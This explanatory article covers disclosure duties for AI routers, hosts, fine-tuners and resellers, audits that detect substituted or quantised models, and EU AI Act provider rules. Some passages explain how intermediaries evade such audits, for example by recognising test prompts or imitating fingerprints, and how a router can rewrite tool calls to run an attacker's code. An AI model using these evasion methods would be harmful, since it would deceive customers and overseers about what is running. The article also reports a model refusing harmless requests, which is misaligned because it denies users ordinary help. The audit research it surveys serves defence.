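# Transparency obligations for intermediaries that change how AI models behave

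## Who stands between developer and user, and what they can change

A transparency obligation for AI intermediaries requires companies that pass on another organisation's AI model to tell customers, users or a regulator what they did that affects how the model behaves. Such a duty can come from a statute, a purchasing rule or a private contract. The models concerned are mostly large language models, which take in text and compute a reply piece by piece. They are used in chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools. The developer of a model is the organisation that trained and first released it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

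Many people reach a model through an intermediary, meaning anyone between developer and user who passes the model on and can change what it does. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests, offers more than 400 models from over 60 companies, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). LiteLLM, free software for running your own forwarding service, has had more than 240 million downloads from a single site. Nobody has a comparable count for companies that download a model and run it themselves. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) found that such use of Chinese models is widespread in the United States and hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

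### The roles in the chain

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion of them. Some developers keep their weights on their own computers or those of a few partners. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so anyone can copy them from sites such as Hugging Face. Models released this way are called open-weight. Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading site of this kind, according to the House report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

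A fine-tuner takes existing weights and trains them further. Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and sold the result as Composer 2. SpaceX has owned Anysphere since August 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi's weights, and the newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that model's additional training data as undisclosed.

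A host, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells access through an endpoint, the network address to which a customer's program sends requests for a named model. A router (also called a gateway or aggregator), such as OpenRouter, forwards each request to one of several hosts or developers. A reseller sells access to another company's model. Microsoft openly resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, where it is also the host. There are also unofficial resellers, which research papers call relays or shadow APIs. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers use them for lower prices, easier payment or models they cannot buy in their own region. Other customers avoid resellers. A sample configuration from Nous Research, which makes software for AI agents, sends requests for GPT-6 Astra only to OpenAI, with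 the comment "never let a reseller serve this one".

The integrator is the last intermediary before the user. It builds a model into its own product or configures it for a customer. Infor, which sells business software, gives its customers access to Anthropic's Claude with Bedrock's filters applied. Airbnb also customises the model. It runs its own versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Since one company often fills two or three of these roles, a disclosure duty works better if it applies to the change rather than to a type of company.

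### One request through four intermediaries

Suppose a tenant types into the help window on a letting agency's website, "My landlord wants to keep my deposit because I painted a wall. Can he do that?" The agency is the integrator, and it buys model access through a router. The router picks a host, which runs an open-weight model that a fine-tuner adapted to housing law. The tenant and the agency are fictional, but real companies document these router and host settings.

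Before the question leaves the agency's server, the agency's software adds a system prompt in front of it, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. In it, the agency might tell the model to discuss only tenancies, keep to four sentences and refer disputes to the agency's own mediator. The instruction about the mediator serves the agency more than the tenant, but technically it looks like any other instruction. The software can also fix the sampling settings. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and then draws from them, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely piece. The agency also decides which tools the model may use. A tool call is a part of the reply, in a fixed format, that makes the agency's software do something, such as open the tenant's file.

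The router then chooses where the request goes. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* explains that the service by default favours cheaper hosts, weighting them by the inverse square of their price, so a host that charges $1 for a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) is nine times as likely to come first as one that charges $3. If the agency has listed backup models, any error moves the request to the next one, including a filtered model's refusal to handle the content. Unless the customer forbids it, the router may also pick a host that does not support every setting in the request, so the agency's temperature setting may have no effect. On requests to Claude, OpenRouter also removes a field that holds tool calls to a strict format, unless the customer sends a particular header, and replaces a standard web-search tool with its own. A router can also skip the model and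 return a cached answer from an earlier request.

The host may run different weights from the ones the fine-tuner released. Most large models store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation uses fewer, often eight or four. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at four, so the host needs far less hardware to run it. The weights have to be rounded, since four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. Many answers come out the same, but OpenRouter warns that quantised models may do worse on some prompts. Customers can restrict a request to a given precision, and the options include "unknown". Without that restriction, the tenant's question may go to any copy on offer.

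Hosts also run filters, separate programs that block or rewrite inputs and outputs. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the filter in Bedrock checks the input first. If the input fails, the customer gets a preset message and the system discards the model's run. If it passes, the filter checks the model's reply and can replace all of it with a preset message or mask the sensitive parts. Bedrock customers configure these filters themselves. On Azure, Microsoft applies a default set of safety measures to every OpenAI model except the speech recogniser Whisper. Besides filters and blocklists, the set includes "prompt transformation", which changes the user's own words.

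A fine-tuner trains a model further before users reach it, changing the weights and so affecting every later answer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of this process. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Besides working code, the scoring rewarded a certain style of communication. It penalised half-finished to-do lists, and it also penalised long deliberation, most sharply on easy tasks. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's manner and habits as well as its skill, and a customer cannot undo those changes with a setting. Some people also merge models, combining the weights of two or more without further training, so a merged model may have several developers.

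The router and the agency can each edit the reply as it travels back along the same path, including any tool calls in it. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that altering one command in a coding assistant's tool call is enough to run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

### Why encryption does not prevent this

Every connection in the tenant's chain can use transport layer security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS protects a message between two machines from anyone who taps or tampers with the line, but the router is one of those machines. It ends the agency's encrypted session and opens a second one to the host. It holds the question, the system prompt, the tool calls and the reply as readable text, so the company running it can read and rewrite them all. Xie and colleagues stress that this is the normal design. The router has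 to find out which model the customer wants, attach its own account credentials and record the usage for billing. Xie and colleagues built a router that shuts out its own operator, but it needs special hardware and a check on the customer's side.

### Why the reply does not give the change away

A customer cannot tell from outside whether a reply is the original or a substitute. A reply about deposits could come from the model the agency chose, a cheaper one, a quantised copy, or the right model under altered instructions. Refusals are also hard to trace. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026), an Azure customer, complained that harmless requests, such as booking a medical appointment, kept getting the answer "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", although the filters were at their lowest setting. When Yoshioka (2025) reported the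 same sentence a few months earlier, a Microsoft forum moderator could say only that it probably came from the model and not from a filter.

The model name in the reply is no better as evidence, because it is a text field that the last intermediary fills in. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* shows a sample reply with the model name "CLAUDE" and an exact version number, even though a filter produced the content, "Blocked due to policy violation", and the token count is zero. Infor reports the filter's action in a separate field, where a programmer can check it, but an intermediary with something to hide could leave that field out. Wu and colleagues note that a relay controls both the invoice and the model name, so neither can confirm the other. When there are several intermediaries in the chain, even a visible fault does not show who caused it.

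Users can't learn much by asking a model what it is, since a system prompt can supply the answer. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement did not mention the model's origin in Kimi. VentureBeat reported that within hours an outside developer had sent the program's traffic through a proxy on their own machine and read the model's identifier in an outgoing request. The proxy let the developer see what a router would see. This worked because Cursor had left a revealing name in the traffic, which a more careful company would have removed.

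### Reasons for altering a model

Intermediaries have legitimate reasons for most of these changes, the most obvious being safety. Microsoft's default filters cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, as well as attempts to insert malicious instructions into a prompt, and a public-facing agency would be careless to operate without something similar. Other changes protect privacy. The gateway software that Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes can replace an email address in a reply with a neutral tag before the caller sees it. Local law may also determine where a model runs or which requests an intermediary can accept, and OpenRouter sells business customers a service that keeps all processing inside the European Union.

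Cost matters to customers as much as to sellers, because a quantised model or a cheap host can make a service affordable when it otherwise would not exist. A narrower task also often calls for a different model. Cursor reports that, by specialising entirely in code, Composer 2 performs as well as the leading systems of its time and costs less to serve than their providers charge.

Intermediaries with bad motives use the same controls as those with good ones. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes how a gateway can substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference in price, conceal a fallback or invent usage, all while returning a normal-looking response. An integrator can use the system prompt to steer users towards its own products. A host saves the same money by quantising a model whether or not it tells anyone. Prohibiting alteration would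 therefore prevent a good deal of safety work, whereas requiring disclosure would mainly burden intermediaries that would rather not disclose their changes.

### Four cases

How much an intermediary ought to say depends on what the customer already knows and what the change does. Four cases need separate treatment.

An accepted change is one that the customer asked for or agreed to. The agency that lists three backup models has accepted a fallback, and OpenRouter returns the name of the model that answered. In their tests of relays, Wu and colleagues likewise allow that a difference from the developer's own service does not by itself show a breach, because a disclosed fallback or added instruction may be part of what the customer bought. But the agency agreed to the fallback without the tenant ever hearing of it. The duty to inform customers is therefore separate from the duty to inform users,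 and an intermediary can meet one while failing the other.

An undisclosed change is harmless if it doesn't affect anything the customer wants from the model. Moving a request between two hosts that run the same weights at the same precision is usually harmless. WSO2's documentation describes a gateway setting that replaces personal details with placeholders before a request reaches the model, then restores them in the response. Using it without telling the customer is usually harmless too. Notifying customers of every such change would make the important notices harder to find. But a change that is usually harmless can still affect some requests. For example, the model can't tell a user how to pronounce a name that has been replaced with a placeholder.

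An undisclosed change matters if it would have altered the customer's decision to buy or if it alters results in use. The four-bit copy that gets deposit law wrong and the hidden instruction about the mediator both meet this test. Composer 2 is a harder case. Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi after users discovered this, and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from that base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The origin may not matter to a programmer who judges the tool by its code, but it might matter a great deal to a federal contractor, since the House report recommends barring Chinese models from contract work, as Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. If the law lets intermediaries decide which changes matter, a company in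 Cursor's position can decide that its model's origin doesn't matter.

An intermediary makes a false claim when it says the customer is getting one model but serves another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this at some of the unofficial endpoints it audited. There is no need to argue about whether the change was important, because the seller named one model and delivered another. It is harder to decide what a model's name covers. Hosts commonly sell quantised copies under the original model's name, so a host that doesn't state the precision is better treated as making an undisclosed change. If the host advertises 16-bit precision and serves 4-bit, it has made a false claim.

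## Testing whether a served model has been altered

A customer who suspects that an endpoint serves an altered model has only black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read the replies but cannot inspect the weights, the system prompt or the routing. To test the endpoint, they have to compare its replies with those from a reference, which is an endpoint or a copy of the weights that they trust to be the real model. The reference is the developer's own endpoint for a closed model such as Claude Opus 5, and can be a copy that the tester runs for an open-weight model.

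Comparing a served model with a reference copy is difficult because models draw tokens at random, so replies to the same question vary. Replies can differ even with the randomness turned off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set two open-weight models to always pick the most likely token, then compared their own copies with those of commercial hosts on 100 questions. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because chips and serving programs differ slightly in how they compute. A tester therefore needs many replies from each side and a statistical rule for deciding when the difference is too large to be due to chance.

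### Comparing answers with the developer's own endpoint

The most intuitive test is to ask the model questions with known answers. In October 2026 Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays this way, each selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They found the relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, and kept those that an individual could join with a small deposit by card or PayPal. Ten advertised prices below the official ones, and the other ten charged the same or more. The sample is not random, and the researchers enlarged it after a pilot with cheap relays.

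The researchers chose 25 questions for each model from 96 candidates. The official model usually answered these correctly, and at least two of three cheaper models usually got them wrong. Some questions concerned recent events, while others needed a large or very capable model. Each relay received every question five times, giving up to 125 answers per model. The human graders did not know which endpoint an answer came from. The researchers flagged a relay if its accuracy differed significantly from the official endpoint's after correcting for multiple tests. They also flagged it if the gap was at least 20 percentage points and close to significant.

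Seven of the ten low-price relays were flagged for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. Wu and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether chance alone could explain the difference. If the 20 relays were split at random into two groups of ten, one group or the other would contain at least seven of the nine flagged relays about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the conventional 5 percent threshold. A stricter count, which kept only flags that held up under four scoring methods, gave p = 0.02. Wu and colleagues added this count after the main one had missed the threshold, and they warn against reading it as stronger evidence.

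### One relay worked through

The relay labelled R01 gave 88 correct answers out of 125 (70.4 percent) when asked for Opus 5. The official endpoint gave 124 (99.2 percent), which is 28.8 percentage points higher.

Fisher's test works here as it did with the cards. The two endpoints together gave 38 wrong answers out of 250. If they behaved alike, each would be expected to give about 19. The actual split was 37 to 1, and the probability of a split at least that uneven between endpoints that behave alike is less than one in ten billion.

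The figure of one in ten billion greatly overstates the evidence. The test treats the 125 answers as independent, but they came from only 25 questions, each asked five times, and a model that lacks a fact will usually get the question wrong all five times. In an extreme case, R01 would have missed seven questions every time and the official endpoint none. Counting each question once would then give seven misses out of 25 against none out of 25, for which Fisher's test gives a probability of about one in a hundred. That is still decent evidence.

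Wu and colleagues checked for this by resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, 20,000 times. The resulting 95 percent interval for R01's gap runs from 12.8 to 46.4 points. The interval applies only to this set of questions, but it is well above zero, and a retest later in October found a gap of 26.4 points. R01 was evidently giving worse answers than the official endpoint.

Why it did so is much less clear. R01 may have sent some or all requests to a cheaper model, or to Opus 5 with extra instructions. In an early pilot, Wu and colleagues told Opus 5 to refuse explicitly when it did not know an answer, and it got 6 of 40 questions right. After they removed that instruction, it got 20 right. The pilot was too small and informal to prove that the instruction caused the change, but the change was larger than R01's deficit.

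### What the exam misses

A relay can also send only part of its traffic to a cheaper model. To see how well the exam detects this, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from the three cheaper models and ran the test on 1,000 simulated relays per mixture. The table gives the percentage of relays that the test flagged.

| Model sold | Cheaper model mixed in | 10% mixed in | 25% | 50% | 100% |
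|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1 | 54.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 4.0 | 77.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

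Luna, OpenAI's own cheaper model, is the hardest substitute to detect. Its knowledge extends to a later date than Astra's, so questions about recent events do not distinguish the two. A relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would have a 4 percent chance of being flagged. Even these detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers had picked the questions using answers from the same cheap models. The exam therefore does not rule out substitution by the 11 relays it did not flag.

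Quantised copies are even harder to detect with a test. Cai and colleagues gave a general-knowledge test to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and an 8-bit copy. The original scored 78.2 percent and the copy 77.8. A host can also conceal an alteration by not disclosing its temperature setting, since a high temperature lowers scores too.

Results also go out of date. Wu and colleagues repeated the exam 11 to 18 days later on 35 of their 36 pairs of relay and model, with fresh official answers. Seven pairs changed status, with five losing their flag and two gaining one. Applying the same statistical correction to both rounds reduces the seven to six. Three of the lost flags had rested on gaps below nine points, so they may have been noise. Other changes are harder to explain as noise. R17 trailed the official Astra by 24 points in the first round and by 3.2 in the second. R02, which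 charges the official price, went from slightly ahead of the official endpoint to 24.8 points behind. Some of its new wrong answers stated that Super Bowl LX had not yet taken place, though it answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. One would expect this pattern if part of the traffic reached an older model.

Wu and colleagues did not retest the official endpoint against itself in the same way, so nobody knows how many pairs would change status even if the relay stayed the same. Whatever that number is, a regulator who relied on one test a year would learn little about the rest of the year.

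### Checks that need little statistics

A single reply can reveal some departures from expected behavior. In their requests for Opus 5, Wu and colleagues declared a tool and forbade the model to use it. Four relays still returned a total of 30 calls to the tool, 24 of them from relay R11. The official endpoint returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round. A customer can check for this without a reference model or a p-value, because the request states the rule. The cause is unclear, however. A relay may have dropped the ban before forwarding the request, or garbled the reply when converting it between formats.

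Wu and colleagues also checked 3,332 replies to coding and setup requests for malicious additions, such as misspelt package names or hidden commands, but confirmed none. Their requests didn't involve passwords, long conversations or running tools, so they would have missed an attack triggered only by one of those.

For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint did. On one Astra question, the official endpoint reported 36 tokens, while R01 and R20 each reported 4,416. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would produce such a surplus. R10 had the largest surplus, which is consistent with the coding program's instructions that the relay seems to add to every request.

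Customers may be paying for these tokens. Six relays let users read their account balance, and at all six the deductions matched the reported usage at list prices to the cent. R11 is the only one of these six that is also among the five with large surpluses, so only its customers are known to have paid for the extra tokens, whatever they were. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also examined billing at ten gateways, along with delay, consistency and memory over several turns.

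### Comparing the text itself

A benchmark that marks each reply right or wrong ignores its wording. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test that takes the wording into account. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the reference model and the endpoint, then tests whether both sets could come from one distribution. Much of the later work builds on this paper.

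They measure the distance between the sets with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a way of scoring how similar two replies are, and Gao and colleagues simply count the positions at which both have the same token or character. Write *k* for that score, *x* and *x′* for two reference replies to a prompt, and *y* and *y′* for two endpoint replies. Then

MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

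Suppose two reference replies agree in 12 places on average, and so do two endpoint replies. If a reference reply and an endpoint reply also agree in 12 places on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0, and the endpoint looks like the reference. If they agree in only nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester pools all the replies, shuffles them into two random sets and recomputes the distance, many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 6.

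Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. With about ten replies per prompt, it detected quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a host adds to text so that the host can recognise the text later. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test prompts. It could barely distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, so the researchers accepted either as genuine.

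They then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed changes that could affect outputs. Together.ai disclosed quantisation and passed every test. Fireworks disclosed that it reused stored answers to similar questions, and one of its endpoints failed. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

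The method works from text alone, but it needs trustworthy reference replies produced under the same settings, and mixing in replies from the genuine model easily weakens it. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit copy with those of the original 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When the copy supplied only a fifth of the replies, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the genuine model. With smaller models, the test did poorly even when every reply came from the copy.

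It can also raise false alarms over trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it flagged one host's copy of Mistral's 7B model in every trial. The host left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, it flagged the model in only 21 percent of trials.

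### Ranks and token probabilities

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that uses more data from the reference model and less from the endpoint. The tester sends the endpoint 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and runs every prompt 100 times on a local copy of the genuine model. The tester then uses the local copy to score all the replies. Each token in a reply is ranked among the local copy's possible next tokens, with the most likely token ranked first. The reply's score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks, so a reply with many unlikely tokens scores high.

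Next, the tester ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks from 100 prompts spread out evenly. If a hidden instruction makes the replies unusual, their ranks cluster near the top. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks and an even spread, gives the p-value.

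The researchers tested the method with different shares of altered replies, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over those shares. The average, out of a maximum of 1, was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for copies quantised to four bits. At eight bits the method mostly failed, averaging 0.05 for two of the three models and 0.13 for the third, and the rival methods did no better overall. On live services, the method flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita in more than 95 percent of trials.

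Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest host has trouble recognising the test and sending it to the genuine model. However, the tester needs a local copy of the model, so the method cannot be used on closed models. For a model as large as Kimi K2.5, the tester must also own or rent the hardware that most customers use a host to avoid.

Some endpoints return the probability of each token along with the text, usually as a logarithm, which can reveal much smaller changes in a model than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token of output and average its log probability. This can detect one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method suits a customer who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since last week, but it would miss an alteration that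 was present from the first day and stayed the same.

A tester can check whether an endpoint runs the right model by comparing its token probabilities with those of a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues call this the strongest of the software methods, though the probabilities vary somewhat between chips and between serving programs. The larger problem is that the probabilities may not be available. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned no token probabilities, and OpenAI returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens. Several large companies had also restricted a related setting after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. An intermediary can avoid this kind of audit by switching off token probabilities.

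### Fingerprints

From all these tests, the customer can learn that an endpoint differs from the reference, but not which model is answering. To try to identify the model, a tester can use fingerprinting, which involves collecting characteristic replies from many known models and finding the closest match to the endpoint's replies.

Models are bad at choosing randomly, each in its own way, and the newest fingerprints use these biases to identify them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each prompt to the relay 50 times and counts the choices. A chi-squared test compares each set of counts with stored counts from the official endpoint, and a second formula combines the five results so that one highly informative prompt can outweigh four uninformative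 ones. The researchers tested all 240 pairings of a claimed model and a different actual one among 16 current models, and detection rates were high, including for pairs from the same family. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) present IRIS, an audit that asks the served model for random numbers or strings. IRIS can name a substitute model if it is in the library of known models, and can estimate what share of the traffic goes to it. Using 17 models, they simulated relays that sent 30 percent of requests to a different model. With 80 requests, IRIS caught these relays 85 percent of the time, wrongly flagged honest ones 1.7 percent of the time, and estimated the share to within about four percentage points. Those figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairings, mostly of closely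 related models, which an advance check had marked as too similar to tell apart. IRIS also beat the rank-based test in a direct comparison, but the comparison used random strings, which suit IRIS, and not the everyday prompts for which Zhu and colleagues designed their method.

Fingerprints can pick up minor differences and miss important ones. Miao and colleagues found that with some models, even a small change to the system prompt or settings made the genuine model fail. IRIS is designed to tolerate changes in temperature, so it will not reveal one even when it matters to the customer. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model, IRIS could tell 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart. They attributed this to quantisation and differences in low-level software, which few customers would consider dishonest in every case.

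One way to test an endpoint is to compare it with a range of legitimate setups. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, observes that an honest host's settings shift all its replies a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few replies that the claimed model would hardly ever give. Looking for those few replies can detect a low rate of substitution without flagging every host that has its own default settings.

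### The audit of shadow APIs

The most widely cited figure on model substitution comes from a fingerprinting test in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The paper traced unofficial resellers through code published with research papers and found 17 services used in 187 papers. It then tested eight models from each of three of the more popular services, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025. LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends set questions and finds the nearest known model, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83 percent) to a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.50 percent) matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

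These failures are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. In a benchmark of endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly failed 3 percent of cases with no substitution and passed 5 percent of substitutions. Model Equality Testing did worse, passing nearly 19 percent of substitutions. But the benchmark did not include a genuine model with added instructions, which is the case LLMmap is most likely to get wrong.

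A failed LLMmap check is more reliable than the name LLMmap gives for the model. At two services, it identified the supposed GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which is unlikely for a model that small. They were also much further from LLMmap's stored profile of GLM-4-9B than the official GPT-5 was from its own. LLMmap always names the closest model in its library, even if the match is poor. Something was probably wrong at those endpoints, but they may not have been running GLM-4-9B.

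Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite failure. Its fingerprint was correct at all three unofficial services, but it averaged about 37 percent there on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, compared with 83.82 percent at the official endpoint. The audit suggests that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, which would leave the fingerprint intact. All three also agreed with the official endpoint on almost exactly the same share of questions, 49.6 percent, so they may have bought from one supplier. Neither explanation is proven. For a patient or a doctor, these endpoints would be worse than many that fail a fingerprint check, and a rule requiring disclosure of only the model's name would not cover the change.

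The audit also found no link between a service's price and its loss of accuracy across 24 endpoints at three companies. That sample is too small to refute the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, although the audit presents the result as a refutation. Given this result and the p-value of 0.07 from the 20 relays, it remains unclear whether price is a useful warning sign.

### From a failed test to a finding

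If an endpoint fails one of these tests twice, with fresh reference replies each time, the tester can say that the endpoint behaved differently from the reference on those prompts and dates. That may be all a customer needs to know to decide whether to stay.

A claim about the cause of a change needs more evidence. Miao and colleagues state that their test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added instructions, document retrieval or tools. A good fingerprint match, a telltale error such as R02's about the Super Bowl, or an identifier left in the traffic can rule out some causes, but seldom all but one. Nothing in a reply reveals intent. The host that dropped a space had most likely made a programming mistake, and a relay may itself be the victim of a supplier further up the chain. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses the term "deceptive model claim" only for a mismatch between the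 model name being sold and the fingerprint, and states that its audit does not establish what the operator intended. Regulators who use the term should define it the same way.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a host can hide a substitution. It can send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise well-known exam questions or fingerprint prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues also cite GhostPrint, which trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. For these reasons, Cai and colleagues look to hardware that can attest which model ran, but this needs the host's cooperation.

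Testing a model's outputs cannot settle whether the customer agreed to a change, which depends on the contract. A disclosure duty would make the tests more useful, because testers could check an intermediary's statement instead of guessing what it did. If a host has to state its precision and added instructions, a tester with the open weights can build a reference with the same changes and check whether the endpoint matches. If a relay declares that it falls back on a named model when it is busy, testers can use the method of Miao and colleagues to estimate how much of the audited traffic that model answered.

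## Deciding whether a change makes an intermediary a provider under EU law

The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, is the main EU law that could require an intermediary to disclose its changes. It places most of its documentation duties on the "provider" and has no general rule requiring anyone who alters a model to report it. An intermediary therefore has to determine whether its change has made it a provider. That depends on whether it altered a general-purpose model or an AI system, who placed the model or system on the EU market, and how extensive the change was.

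The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider need not charge for it. A company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, even if it never sells the system.

### Model or system

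The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as text, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many such systems.

The Act does not set a numerical threshold for when a model counts as general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes about 10²³ of them. Some models that don't meet these criteria still count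 as general-purpose, and some that meet them don't. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation alter the model's weights, while a system prompt, a filter or a set of tools alters only the system around the model. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and one company can have duties under both.

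A host's endpoint is harder to classify. It serves a model, but the host's filters and default instructions might also make it a "general-purpose AI system". The Act defines this as a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. The definitions do not settle how much a host has to add before a served model becomes a system.

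### Who placed it on the market

Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer can do this by uploading the weights to a public repository, opening an endpoint, or copying the model onto a customer's computers. Someone who later supplies the same model does not place it on the market again. In the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is the model's provider, and the other company is not. By the same reasoning, a host that downloads published weights and sells access to them is not the model's provider.

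The Act calls a company that passes on someone else's AI system a "distributor", but it has no equivalent role for a host or router that passes on a model. The host or router therefore has no duties under the rules for models unless it changes the model enough to become a provider. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists four key actors in the chain (model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers), but not hosts or routers.

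An intermediary can also become a provider without changing the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use inside the EU, the Commission regards a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there as the model's provider. The company would have to supply documentation and a summary of training data for a model it did not train, and it may be unable to produce either. An integrator should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before it considers how much it has altered the model.

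### The one-third line

Recital 97 of the Act acknowledges that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when they become the new model's provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests ways for the parties to address this uncertainty by contract. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these models.

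The Commission uses training compute, the number of operations spent on training, as an indicator of significant change. A modification exceeds the threshold if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same amount of text takes more operations for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered some changes to large models but not the same changes to small ones.

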